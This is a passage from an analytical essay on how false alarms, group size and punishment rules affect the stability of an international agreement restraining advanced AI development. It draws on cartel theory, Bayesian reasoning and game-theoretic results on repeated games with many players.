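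Shared errors do not change the average number of false alarms per quarter, which stays at nα (one every ten quarters in the standard case), but they make the alarms more likely to fall in the same quarter. With independent errors, quarters with at least one false alarm have just over one on average. At ρ = 0.5, the average is about 1.5. With identical errors, all ten parties come under suspicion at once, on average every 25 years.

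### When every state judges every other

All of this assumes a joint secretariat that reaches one verdict on each party. States that don't trust a common body could instead judge each other from their own intelligence. Each of the n states then judges the other n − 1, for a total of n(n − 1) judgments per review.

| Parties | Verdicts by a joint secretariat | Chance of a false alarm | Judgments by individual states | Chance of a false alarm |
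|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 5 | 5% | 20 | 18% |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 90 | 60% |
| 20 | 20 | 18% | 380 | 98% |

The chances are per quarter and assume α = 1% for every judgment and independent errors. The arrangements are equivalent for two parties, so experience with a bilateral treaty would not show how they differ with more parties.

The percentages for individual states are too high, since agencies looking at similar satellite images or intercepted messages would often make the same mistake. If eight of ten states relied entirely on American and Chinese assessments, the United States and China would each judge the other nine states, making 18 separate judgments. The chance of a false alarm would then be about 17%, far below 60% but still well above the 10% for a joint secretariat.

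Separate judgments also let the parties disagree about who is at fault. A related problem arises in models of indirect reciprocity, where people cooperate with those who have a good reputation and refuse those who don't. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* contrasts models in which a central authority assigns public reputations, so everyone's views match, with ones in which individuals judge from private information. When judgments are private, a single misreading can start a disagreement that spreads, because the people who disagree then interpret each later action differently.

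In an AI agreement, state A might wrongly conclude that B is cheating and cut off B's chip supplies. C, whose own evidence shows no cheating by B, would see A breaking the agreement for no reason. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* describes how such errors can lead to a cascade of bad reputations and eventually end cooperation. The paper models strangers in large populations, not a few governments that can talk to each other, so it shows how the damage could spread but not how likely that is. A joint secretariat could also be wrong about B, but A and C would at least receive the same verdict.

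### What a single alarm proves

When an alarm does occur, the parties will want to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on α and d, and also on how common violations were to begin with, which statisticians call the base rate or prior. If π is the chance that a given party is violating the agreement in a given quarter, Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α)

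Let π be 1%, α 1% and d 70%. The running example gives d = 75%, but the value here is lower because a state that knows how the secretariat works would try to keep its signal down. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), distinguishes inspection from ordinary statistical testing on the grounds that the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide illegal actions. The reduction to 70% is a guess, and a skilled violator might lower d much further.

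Under these assumptions, 100 out of 10,000 quarterly reviews of single parties would involve a party that is cheating, and 70 of those would set off an alarm. The other 9,900 would involve a complying party, and 99 of those would also set off an alarm. Only 70 of the 169 alarms, or about 41%, would be real, so an accusation based on the alarm alone would be wrong more often than right, even though the test clears 99% of complying parties.

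The prior is the least certain number in the calculation, because no AI agreement exists from which to estimate it. If violations occurred in 0.1% of reviews instead of 1%, only 6.5% of alarms would be real, and if they occurred in 10%, 89% of alarms would be real. Governments that disagree about how likely a suspect is to have committed a violation could apply the same rule correctly to the same alarm and reach opposite conclusions. Deterring violations also makes alarms less credible, because it lowers π without changing α.

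The number of parties does not appear in the formula. Over many reviews, n similar parties produce real alarms in proportion to nπd and false ones in proportion to n(1 − π)α, so n cancels. Going from two parties to ten multiplies both kinds of alarm by five and leaves the share at 41%. Some of the added alarms are therefore real. If each of ten parties independently has a 1% chance of cheating in a quarter, the chance that at least one is cheating is almost 10%.

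The share of alarms that are real falls if the new members are less likely to cheat. Suppose the two original parties, the United States and China, each have a 1% prior probability of cheating, and eight hosts without advanced AI developers join with a prior of 0.1% each. If α and d are the same for all ten, about 16% of all alarms will be real. But the secretariat knows which party set off the alarm, so it has no reason to use that average. An alarm about either original party is 41% likely to be real, while an alarm about a host is 6.5% likely to be real. If the hosts also had a lower false-alarm rate of 0.1%, as their smaller stocks of chips might allow, an alarm about a host would be as credible as one about an original party.

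## What false alarms cost when every party responds

The simplest collective response is a fixed rule. When any party's signal crosses the alarm threshold, every party suspends its restraint for T reviews, then all resume. With quarterly reviews and T = 4, one alarm suspends restraint for a year. The parties don't have to agree on who cheated, or even believe that anyone did.

This looks wasteful because, in an agreement that works, all the suspended parties have been complying. Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit output and keep prices high. A cartel usually can't take a cheating member to court, so its members have to enforce the agreement themselves, as the parties to an AI restraint agreement would.

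### Price wars without cheating

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which each firm knows only its own output and the market price. A low price may mean that some firm has secretly produced more than its share, or just that customers are buying less. The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all return to the output they would choose without a cartel (the Cournot output), and everyone's profits drop. After a fixed number of periods, they restrict output again until the price next falls below the trigger.

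A firm that secretly overproduces earns more immediately, but it also pushes the price down and makes a price war more likely. With a suitable trigger price and a long enough price war, the expected loss outweighs the gain and no firm overproduces. Every price war then results from weak demand. The firms know this, because each can work out that the others had no reason to cheat.

Firms have to respond to low prices with a price war even when they are sure everyone complied. If they didn't, overproducing would carry no penalty and they would stop complying. No single firm loses by joining the price war, because once the others have raised their output, it earns most by raising its own. Green and Porter showed that recurring price wars can be part of how a working cartel holds together. Earlier economists had usually taken them as a sign that firms kept trying and failing to form a cartel.

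In an AI agreement, the compliance signal corresponds to the price, measurement errors to shifts in demand, and a suspension to a price war. The threat to resume training is believable for much the same reason as the threat of a price war. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative payoffs for two countries that might pause development of the most advanced AI. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, the one advancing gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. A country that finds the other advancing gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by continuing to pause, so it will restart. Gan assumes that every finding of a violation is true, and notes that false findings could make agreement harder.

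The best-known test of the cartel theory is the Joint Executive Committee, an American railroad cartel of the 1880s. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 and found that the railroads switched between cooperative and competitive pricing. The estimates were close to one of Green and Porter's worked examples, with an average of one price war a year, lasting ten weeks. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-examined the case and found some support for the theory.

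Other work on the same railroads suggests that misread demand was only one cause of the cartel's instability. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee*, link that instability to mistaken expectations about grain prices. The working paper *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* found that unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new firms both helped to explain price cuts.

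### How much of the time restraint holds

A cartel's members watch one price, but the secretariat reads a separate signal for each party, so every new member adds another way to start a suspension. Let Q be the aggregate false-alarm rate per review. On average, 1/Q reviews pass up to and including the one with the alarm, and T reviews of suspension follow. If nobody cheats, restraint therefore holds for this share of the time:

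share of time with restraint = 1 / (1 + QT)

Green and Porter derive the same expression for their cartel. In their example, a price war has a 2.5% chance of starting in each normal week and lasts ten weeks, so the firms cooperate 80% of the time.

If each party to an AI agreement has a 1% chance of a false alarm each quarter (α = 1%) and each suspension lasts four quarters (T = 4), restraint holds 93% of the time with two parties, 84% with five, 72% with ten and 58% with twenty. If half of the variance in ten parties' errors is common to all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter (Q) falls from 9.6% to 6.7%, and restraint holds 79% of the time. If ten parties judged each other separately and any one judgment could start a suspension, Q would be about 60% and restraint would hold 30% of the time.

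These percentages could understate the damage. A cartel that spends a fifth of its time in price wars loses about a fifth of its extra profit and can then return to where it was. But the models that developers train during a suspension still exist when it ends. If the parties want to keep anyone from building a particular kind of system, one year without restraint might defeat the purpose. An agreement that only requires states to declare large training runs would lose less, although its members would go a year without warning of each other's runs.

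False alarms also make states less willing to bear the costs of joining. At the start of the pause in Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperation, and monitoring strong enough to deter a secret advance costs it about 0.86. If restraint held only 58% of the time, the gain would shrink to about 0.87 and a country would have almost no reason to sign. This comparison is rough because it applies monitoring costs for two countries to a group of twenty.

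### Why deterrence weakens too

More parties also make the threat of suspension less effective. Consider a party that is thinking about cheating for one quarter. If it complies, its own signal sets off an alarm with probability α, and if it cheats, with probability d. The difference matters only when none of the other n − 1 parties sets off a false alarm in the same quarter, because otherwise the suspension comes anyway. One violation therefore raises the chance of a suspension by

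(1 − α)^(n−1) × (d − α)

In the running example, with α = 1% and d = 75%, a violation raises the chance of an alarm that quarter by 73 percentage points when there are two parties and by 61 when there are twenty. The drop is modest because most quarters still have no false alarms.

The other effect is on what the violator stands to lose. Let g be what a party gains from a quarter of mutual restraint compared with a quarter of racing. Since restraint holds only part of the time, the agreement is worth an average of g / (1 + QT) a quarter, and a suspension costs T quarters of that average. It doesn't cost the full T × g, because false alarms would have spoiled some of those quarters anyway. Let b be the extra benefit a party gets from cheating for one quarter instead of complying. A party that cares equally about the present and the future will comply if

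b ≤ (1 − α)^(n−1) × (d − α) × T × g / (1 + QT)

Green and Porter have a similar condition, but their firms choose how much to overproduce, so they weigh the profit from a little more output against a slightly higher risk of a price war. Here a state either cheats or doesn't. The table gives both sides of the threat for T = 4, in quarters of g.

| Parties | Rise in the chance of suspension from one violation | Cost of a suspension, in quarters of g | Largest b that the threat deters, in quarters of g |
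|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73 points | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 71 points | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 68 points | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 61 points | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 45 points | 1.6 | 0.7 |

Whether a threat of this size is enough depends on b, which nobody has measured, but Gan's payoffs give a rough figure. Over a 36-month pause, restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing, or 0.125 a quarter. A secret advance is worth a further 0.7. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind needs 12 months to make one, so spreading the 0.7 evenly gives 0.175 for each quarter of cheating. On these numbers b is 1.4 times g. The condition holds for up to twenty parties, so an agreement across the G20 would be right at the limit.

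Assuming that a secret program's value builds up evenly favors the cheater, because if the program were worth nothing until it was complete, the state would have to escape detection in four reviews in a row. Discounting has little effect. If a party values each quarter 2% less than the one before, the limit falls from twenty parties to nineteen. Detection matters much more. If a skilled violator could lower d from 75% to 50%, the condition would fail once there were eight parties, so an agreement between the United States, China and the five countries in the American chip-licensing rule could not add another member and still meet it.

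The limit also falls over time. Computing power keeps growing while states pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. In Gan's calibration, the catch-up time drops from 12 months to 8.6 after one year of compliance and 5.7 after two. With the same payoffs, each quarter of cheating then brings a larger gain, so the condition holds for at most ten parties after one year and fails even for two parties after two years. In Gan's own example, which has no false alarms and a monitoring cost that rises as the response time shrinks, cooperation lasts until about month 19.

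Not every party has the same b. The condition could hold easily for a country that only hosts data centers, but its false alarms still weaken the threat against the United States and China, the parties with something to gain from a secret run.

### Longer suspensions or looser limits

Doubling the suspension length T from four quarters to eight raises the limit from twenty parties to thirty, but with thirty parties restraint would then hold only 32% of the time. A suspension of one quarter would let ten parties keep up restraint 91% of the time, but it would not deter cheating worth 1.4 quarters of g, even with only two parties.

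Lengthening the suspension also helps only up to a point. A party can't lose more than g/Q from a suspension, however long it lasts, because that is all it could expect from the agreement before the next false alarm. With ten parties, g/Q is about ten and a half quarters' worth of g, and with twenty it is about five and a half. For the values used here, no length of suspension would deter cheating in a group of 43 or more.

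States might instead value the agreement more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the criticism that AI agreements would be unstable because each state would be tempted to defect and restart the race. It argues that agreements are more stable when they reduce the chance of catastrophe more, because a state then loses more by abandoning them. In the condition above, this means a larger g. If g doubled and b stayed the same, the limit would rise from twenty parties to fifty. But a more dangerous race also makes each false alarm more dangerous, since a false alarm would start that race.

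The parties could also ask for less restraint from each other. Green and Porter point out that a cartel usually does better to produce somewhat more than the output that would maximize its joint profits, because this lowers the temptation to cheat and allows fewer and shorter price wars. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, found that when a cartel sets its trigger price and the length of its price wars optimally, total output never falls as the number of firms rises, and in the limit it reaches the level of an industry with no cartel. More variable demand never lowers output either.

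For an AI agreement, this suggests that the lowest compute threshold the parties can enforce would rise with membership until it no longer restrained anybody. The comparison with cartels is imperfect, though. Levenstein and Suslow explain in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) that each firm in a larger cartel gets a smaller share of the same monopoly profit, while a cheater can still capture nearly the whole market for one period. Each state, however, gets the full benefit of safety from an AI catastrophe no matter how many others join, so part of the reason large cartels struggle doesn't apply to states. States do face errors in their own separate signals, a problem Porter's firms don't have because they all observe the same price.

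### Suspensions that never end

In Green and Porter's model, cooperation always resumes on schedule, but states might not manage that. While an agreement is suspended, laboratories hire people, sign contracts for data centers and start training runs they won't want to abandon. One party may pull far enough ahead to lose interest in restraint, or fall behind and refuse to freeze the gap. Gan shows that racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation is possible, because neither country gains by pausing alone if each expects the other to race. All parties could therefore want to resume cooperation and still wait for someone else to go first.

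If one suspension in five is never lifted (an invented figure) and T = 4, an agreement between two complying parties lasts 67 years on average, including temporary suspensions. The average falls to 17 years with ten parties and about 11 with twenty. Because a large agreement is suspended more often than a small one, it needs a more reliable way to restart.

Some strategies in game theory deliberately make the suspension permanent. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) study players who cooperate until a statistical test finds enough evidence that someone has deviated, then punish forever. With the standard 1% false-alarm rate applied afresh to each party every quarter, this rule would almost certainly end an agreement of ten complying parties within ten years.

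Capitaine and colleagues propose one version that avoids this. The players test continuously and keep the chance of ever punishing a complying player below a level they set in advance, even if the agreement never ends. But this deters only players who would cheat in the same way in every round, so it wouldn't deter a state planning a single secret training run. Their other version tests each block of rounds separately, much as a secretariat would with quarterly reviews. It deters any pattern of cheating, but it no longer limits the chance of a false punishment over the life of the agreement.

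### Alarms that parties learn to ignore

An agreement could also fail because governments stop responding to alarms with suspensions. After several years in which the threat of suspension has worked, they will notice that each suspension lost them a year of restraint and uncovered no violation. An official who recommends ignoring the next alarm could cite that experience, and ignoring it would do no immediate harm.

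Ignoring some share of alarms at random reduces spurious suspensions, but it also makes later cheating more tempting because a violation is less likely to lead to a suspension. Larger groups have more alarms to tire of, yet they can ignore a smaller share of them without losing deterrence. With b at 1.4 times g and T = 4, two parties could ignore up to half of all alarms and still deter each other. Ten parties could ignore about a third, which would raise the share of time that restraint holds from 72% to 80%. Twenty parties could ignore only about 2%.

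Fatigue is also hard for other parties to detect. A government can't be sure how many alarms the others would still act on, and the others may not know themselves until one arrives. Once a party concludes that nobody will respond, cheating becomes worthwhile and the base rate of violations rises. The parties would then be ignoring alarms just as each one became more likely to be real.

### Governments that use their judgment

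It is fair to object that no government behaves like this. A president who hears that Brazil's chip accounts don't add up will ask for an explanation, probably more than once, before letting every laboratory in the country resume training. The model assumes a year-long suspension that starts automatically, whatever anyone believes about the evidence. That assumption is convenient for modeling, but a treaty is unlikely to include such a clause.

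Real cartels weren't so mechanical either. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed many empirical studies and found that members of successful cartels much prefer watching each other closely to fighting price wars. They set up joint sales agencies or report regularly to one another, and some leave routine monitoring and negotiation to lower-level managers while executives settle policy. Cheating only occasionally breaks up cartels. New competitors and disputes over how to adjust the deal are more common causes, and many price wars grow out of those disputes. The average cartel in these studies lasted about five years, though many broke up within one and some lasted decades. The samples are not random, since some contain only cartels that prosecutors caught.

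So the figures of 72% and 58% are not forecasts. Governments that investigate before they respond will suspend less often than the model assumes, and a targeted response could avoid suspending the others at all. But judgment helps only to the extent that it separates false alarms from real ones. A government that ignores alarms because it dislikes the consequences reduces its chance of punishing a violator in the same proportion as false responses, as in the calculation for ignored alarms. Deterrence requires some real chance of a response, so responses will sometimes fall on states that have done nothing wrong.

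When each government decides for itself how to respond, adding parties also raises the chance that at least one resumes training. Suppose that after an alarm about one party, each of the others has a 5% chance of resuming whatever the explanation, because of domestic politics or a particular distrust of the suspect. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one resumes is 37% with ten parties and 62% with twenty. Governments that talk to each other won't decide independently, and a small host's decision to resume might not bother anyone. But if the United States or China resumes, the other has little reason to keep holding back.

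## Group size, information and targeted responses

Under a collective response, every new party adds false alarms that harm all the others. A large agreement could avoid much of this if the evidence identified a suspect and the response harmed only that suspect. Game theorists have worked out how much information and patience this requires as a group grows. Most of them were thinking of firms, villages or online markets, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to a treaty among states.

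### Reciprocity in a group

Reciprocity is the simplest way for a group to enforce a deal without a central authority. Each member keeps to the deal as long as the others do. A group of ten also has to settle how many members must break the deal before the rest stop keeping it. Under the strictest rule, one is enough. FAO's textbook chapter *The role of decentralized punishment* explains that everyone can go on cooperating under this rule, provided they can tell when somebody has cheated and expect to keep dealing with one another.

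*Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action* (Bendor and Mookherjee, 1987) models collective action as a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone contributes. Reciprocity can sustain cooperation when monitoring is perfect, but its value falls quickly when monitoring is uncertain, and rewards and penalties that a central body aims at individual members become relatively more useful. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) summarizes another finding from the 1987 paper, that for any given level of patience, cooperation cannot last once the group exceeds a critical size.

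The arrangement that did best in Bendor and Mookherjee's model combined reciprocity within small subgroups with individual penalties handled by the center. It was more stable than pure reciprocity and often secured more cooperation than central control alone. *The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action* (Schwartz and Tomz, 1997) later corrected a mathematical error in the model. The correction strengthened the case for central control, because a headquarters can find untalented members and replace them. That advantage means little for a treaty, since a secretariat can't replace a member such as China with a more reliable country. A secretariat would also have no penalties of its own, so the parties would have to carry out whatever it recommended.

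### One signal for everyone

Suppose the secretariat had no separate signal for each party. It might know only how many advanced chips the world's factories had made and how many of those chips the parties together could account for. A gap between the two numbers would suggest that somebody was hiding chips, but it wouldn't show who.

A combined signal like this gets worse as the group grows. If the secretariat sees only the sum of n signals like those in the running example, the standard deviation of the errors is √n times that of one party, so a single violation shifts the sum by only 3/√n standard deviations instead of three. With a threshold that gives a 1% chance of a false alarm per quarter, the secretariat would detect a single violator 42% of the time among two parties, 16% among five, 8% among ten and 5% among twenty. Reading twenty parties separately creates more chances for a false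 alarm, but even with thresholds strict enough to keep the total chance at 1%, the secretariat would detect the violator 39% of the time.

Rasmusen and Zenger studied the same problem in teams of workers whose manager sees only total output. The manager deters shirking by threatening to punish the whole team when output falls below a threshold. Bad luck can also lower output, and mistaken punishment does more harm in larger teams. They conclude that large teams must either accept low effort or monitor their members individually.

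Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved a general version. They start from the most that one player can change the chance of any signal by behaving differently, and split this into a proportional change, ε, and an absolute one, γ. (The measure comes from differential privacy, a standard for protecting individuals' data.) If payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, no equilibrium can hold a player back from cheating that gains more than

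δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)

Here δ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps if it arrives one round later. The argument is that only the fear of later punishment stops a player from making a tempting move, and a move that barely changes what the others observe will barely change how they behave. If players value each round 2% less than the one before, δ is 0.98 and δ/(1 − δ) is 49. A player who could shift the chance of any signal by only one percentage point would then cheat for any gain above 0.49.

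Pai and colleagues show that when players see only a noisy count of how many chose each action, one player's influence shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n as the number of players, n, grows. In a large enough group, players can sustain only behavior that would already be in their interest in a single round. Pai and colleagues find a similar result for a version of Green and Porter's cartel model, in which firms observe only a price.

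### Information per party

Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2026) gives the fullest account of how group size, information and patience trade off. In its model, each player's action leads to a partly random individual outcome, with the randomness independent across players, and everyone then sees a public signal that depends only on the outcomes. For an AI agreement, the action would be complying or cheating, the outcome would be whether that party's evidence crosses the alarm threshold, and the signal would be whatever the secretariat announces.

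The measure of information is channel capacity, C, the most that one round's signal can be expected to reduce uncertainty about all the players' outcomes. A single yes-or-no announcement has a capacity of at most one bit (log 2, or about 0.69). Twenty separate yes-or-no announcements have up to twenty times that capacity.

Their first theorem concerns the ratio

(1 − δ) × n / C

which compares impatience, 1 − δ, with the information per player, C/n. If this ratio is very large, cooperation is impossible. More exactly, the gain from cheating that players pass up, averaged over all of them, is at most

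√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/n) × √2 × (1 − 2r)/r × u

where r is a lower limit on the chance of every possible outcome, whatever a player does, and u is the gap between a player's best and worst payoff in one round. As C/n shrinks toward zero, so does this bound.

The proof has two main steps. First, a player's action can affect the signal only through that player's outcome, so the signal can't respond much to the action without revealing much about the outcome. Second, because the players' errors are independent, the signal's information about each player adds up to at most C across all players. The signal therefore carries at most C/n about the average player, which limits the incentive to cooperate.

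If everyone acted exactly as intended and a public announcement each round showed reliably whether anybody had cheated, that one bit of information could support cooperation in a group of any size. But if errors occur independently across parties, somebody in a large group nearly always appears to have cheated, so one more cheater rarely changes the announcement.

Separate signals for each party avoid this limit because C then grows in proportion to n. If the secretariat reports on each party individually, twenty parties generate ten times as much information as two, and C/n stays the same. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of online rating systems, where each seller has a separate score. In a cartel, by contrast, a single noisy market price can carry only so much information, however many firms affect it. The limit still holds if only a mediator sees the signal and privately tells each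 player what to do, so a secretariat working from one combined signal couldn't avoid it by keeping its evidence confidential.

### Auditing parties at random

Sugaya and Wolitzky's second theorem shows that fairly little information is enough if the group uses it well. Suppose that in each round every player has a probability η of an audit that reveals that player's outcome to everyone. Almost any pattern of cooperation that benefits all players can then be an equilibrium as long as

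(1 − δ) × log n / η

is close to zero. In terms of total information, cooperation is possible when (1 − δ) × n × log n / C is close to zero and impossible when (1 − δ) × n / C is very large. The two conditions differ only by the factor log n, which roughly doubles when a group grows from five members to thirty.

In this equilibrium, each player has an account that rises or falls with that player's own audit results, and the group settles the accounts after a long block of rounds. If any account drifts too far by chance, the group can no longer reward or punish that player properly, and every player has to change behavior. The risk of this happening to at least one account grows in proportion to n, like the aggregate false-alarm rate when α is small. But the risk falls exponentially as players become more patient or audits more frequent, so a modest increase in patience or audit frequency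 makes up for many extra members.

An AI secretariat could use the same idea to save effort. Suppose it fully reviewed each party in only one quarter out of four, chosen by lot after the quarter had ended so that nobody knew when it was safe to cheat. The chance of detecting a violation in any quarter would fall from 75% to about 19%, and the chance of a false alarm about a complying party from 1% to 0.25%. The penalty for a confirmed alarm would have to be four times as large to deter as well as before, but complying parties would face it a quarter as often, so their expected penalty would be the same. This works only if the parties can impose a penalty that large.

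### Punishing everyone together

The third theorem covers collective punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider what they call co-linear equilibria, in which the players' future payoffs always move along a line, so that in the simplest case everyone gains or loses together. Green and Porter's price wars are of this kind. The theorem shows that cooperation is impossible if, for some ρ above zero,

(1 − δ) × exp(n^(1 − ρ))

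is very large. In other words, 1/(1 − δ), which measures patience, has to grow almost exponentially with the size of the group. Better monitoring doesn't remove this obstacle, since even perfect knowledge of every player's outcome ends in a single decision on whether to punish everyone.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's simplified proof assumes that each player's outcome is either good or bad and that the group punishes everyone when too few outcomes are good. Let z be how far below its average, in standard deviations, the number of good outcomes must fall, so z is negative. Let τ be the size of the punishment and v the gain from cheating. The rule has to satisfy two conditions:

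φ(z) / √(r(1 − r)n) × τ ≥ v

Φ(z) × τ ≤ u

Φ(z) is the chance that the group fails the test with nobody cheating, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. On the left of the first condition is the approximate chance that one player's outcome decides the result, multiplied by the punishment, and this must be at least as large as the gain from cheating. The second condition says that mistaken punishments can't cost more than the game is worth. Dividing one by the other gives

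φ(z) / Φ(z) ≥ v × √(r(1 − r)n) / u

When z is far below zero, the left side is roughly |z|. The threshold's distance from the average must therefore grow in proportion to √n, which makes φ(z) shrink exponentially with n. To offset this shrinking chance of being decisive, τ has to grow exponentially. But a player can lose at most the full value of the future, u/(1 − δ).

Sugaya and Wolitzky present the theorem as a formal version of a remark by the philosopher David Hume. Hume wrote that two neighbors can agree to drain a shared meadow because each knows that backing out would mean "the abandoning of the whole project," but that a thousand people cannot.

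### Requiring more than one alarm

A treaty with collective suspensions could try to follow this logic by suspending restraint only after several parties set off alarms in the same quarter. Suppose there are 20 complying parties and α = 5%, which gives d = 91% in the running example. As before, a quarter of cheating is worth 1.4 times g, the gain from a quarter of mutual restraint.

| Alarms needed to suspend | False suspensions per quarter | Chance that one party's own signal decides | Shortest suspension that deters cheating |
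|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 38% | none is long enough |
| 2 | 26% | 38% | none is long enough |
| 3 | 8% | 18% | 29 quarters |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 60 quarters |

When one alarm is enough, a party's own signal changes the outcome only if none of the other 19 has set off a false alarm. When two are needed, it changes the outcome only if exactly one of the other 19 has. With these numbers, each condition has a 38% chance of being met, so requiring a second alarm removes more than half of the false suspensions without weakening deterrence. Requiring a third cuts false suspensions from 26% to 8%, but it also halves the chance that a violator's own signal changes the outcome.

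Requiring more alarms before a suspension raises the ratio between the two chances, from about 0.6 with one alarm to 3.4 with four. The ratio must be high enough for the threat of suspension to outweigh the temptation to cheat before mistaken suspensions use up the agreement's value. In this example, it is high enough only if the rule requires at least three alarms. But a stricter rule also makes cheating less likely to affect whether a suspension happens, so the suspension has to be much longer. If parties value each quarter 2% less than the one before, the three-alarm rule needs a suspension of 45 quarters, over eleven years, and the four-alarm rule fails even if the suspension is permanent.

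A further loss arises if some parties already cheat. The FAO chapter considers a group that stops cooperating only after at least M other members have defected, and finds an equilibrium in which M − 1 members never cooperate and the rest do. An AI agreement that needed two alarms could similarly end up tolerating one known violator. That violator would make the agreement fragile, since almost any false alarm about another party would then be the second alarm needed for a suspension. With 20 parties, the chance of a suspension in a given quarter would rise from 26% to 59%.

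Requiring several alarms also makes sense only if false alarms are common. A violation makes the evidence look much worse for only one party, so a rule that requires several alarms acts on it only if there are also false alarms about other parties. With ten parties and α = 1%, requiring a second alarm would cut the chance that a party's own signal decides whether there is a suspension from 91% to 8%. With 20 parties, a single-alarm rule at α = 1% deters violations with a suspension of only four quarters, far better than anything in the table.

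The advantage of counting alarms appears in larger groups. With α still at 1%, the next table gives the number of required alarms that allows the shortest suspension for each group size.

| Parties | Alarms needed to suspend | Shortest suspension that deters cheating | Share of time with restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 quarters | 78% |
| 20 | 1 | 4 quarters | 58% |
| 50 | 2 | 15 quarters | 43% |
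| 100 | 3 | 58 quarters | 18% |
| 200 | 6 | 390 quarters | 14% |

If one alarm is enough to trigger a suspension, the agreement is limited to 42 parties. Requiring a well-chosen number of alarms removes that limit, but the suspension needed then grows from one year for 20 parties to almost a century for 200. With the 2% discount, no suspension would be long enough for 100 parties.

### How well the theorems fit five to thirty states

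An AI agreement would probably have between five and thirty parties. The theorems describe what happens as groups become very large, and their bounds rule out nothing at treaty size. With a single yes-or-no signal, δ = 0.98 and r = 5%, which matches a 5% false-alarm rate, Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound on the average gain from cheating among 20 parties is 33 times the largest gain possible. It excludes nothing until there are about 22,000 parties. Pai and colleagues' bound, applied to the sum of signals in the running example, starts to exclude something at about 3,400. For groups this small, the direct calculations are a better guide. They show that collective suspension works at ten parties, works at 20 but with considerable waste, and hardly works at 100.

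Sugaya and Wolitzky allow the public signal to contain shared errors, but each player's outcome must also have some randomness of its own. If errors are independent only between groups of K players, K × C replaces C in their first theorem. If everyone's errors can be linked, the bound no longer gets tighter as the group grows. Their auditing theorem has a stricter condition, that each player's signal depends only on that player's outcome. Sugaya and Wolitzky don't know whether the result holds without this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover a flawed sensor or classifier that misjudges several states at once.

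A more serious difficulty is that the theorems assume the gain from cheating has a limit that doesn't rise with the size of the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky give price competition as an exception when the market grows with the number of firms, because a cheater can undercut all the others and take the whole market. A secret lead in AI might be similar if its value grew with the number of states holding back. A decisive and permanent lead would be worse, since no later response could undo it. Separate signals would then help only if they gave warning in time.

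The first theorem limits the average temptation across all players, so it permits a few strongly tempted players if the group watches them closely. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a seller who can save money by supplying poor quality to many buyers. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, so one accurate signal about the seller is enough however many buyers there are. With a 5% error rate and reasonably patient players, everyone gets about 94% of the payoff from full cooperation. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would be most like the seller, and most hosts would be closer to buyers. The information needed would then depend more on the number of states able to train advanced AI than on total membership.

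Even where cooperation is an equilibrium, the parties may not choose it. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) ran laboratory games that varied the number of players while keeping constant the minimum patience that cooperation requires. People still cooperated less in larger groups, which the researchers attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do. Governments can talk and sign documents, which should reduce that uncertainty, but a group of 20 probably still starts at some disadvantage.

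### Responses that fall on the suspect

Suppose a response costs the suspect an amount K and costs nobody else anything. Cheating for one quarter raises a party's own chance of paying K by d − α, whatever the evidence shows about the others. The threat therefore deters cheating if

b ≤ (d − α) × K

The penalty K needed to deter cheating does not depend on the number of parties. If a complying party has a 1% chance of a false alarm each quarter (α), a violation has a 75% chance of being detected (d), and the gain from cheating (b) is 1.4 times a party's quarterly benefit from the agreement (g), K has to be about 1.9 times g. A complying party would incur this penalty by mistake once every 25 years on average and lose about 2% of the agreement's value to it. Under a four-quarter collective suspension, each of 20 parties would lose 42%. At least one of the 20 would come under false suspicion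 in 18% of quarters under either response, but each false alarm does less damage when the penalty is targeted.

Large groups that cooperate seem to work this way. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which organizes more than 7,000 producers and over 90% of Canadian output. It tracks each member's sales and can impound the syrup of those who break its rules, fine them and eventually seize their farms. The federation has a government behind it, which a treaty would not. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, surveys cases with less legal support, such as eBay, where buyers avoid sellers with bad ratings. When eBay's buyers and sellers rated each other, sellers often answered a bad rating with one of their own, and in 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers. States that judged each other directly might retaliate in the same way, which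 is one more reason to have a joint secretariat issue the findings.

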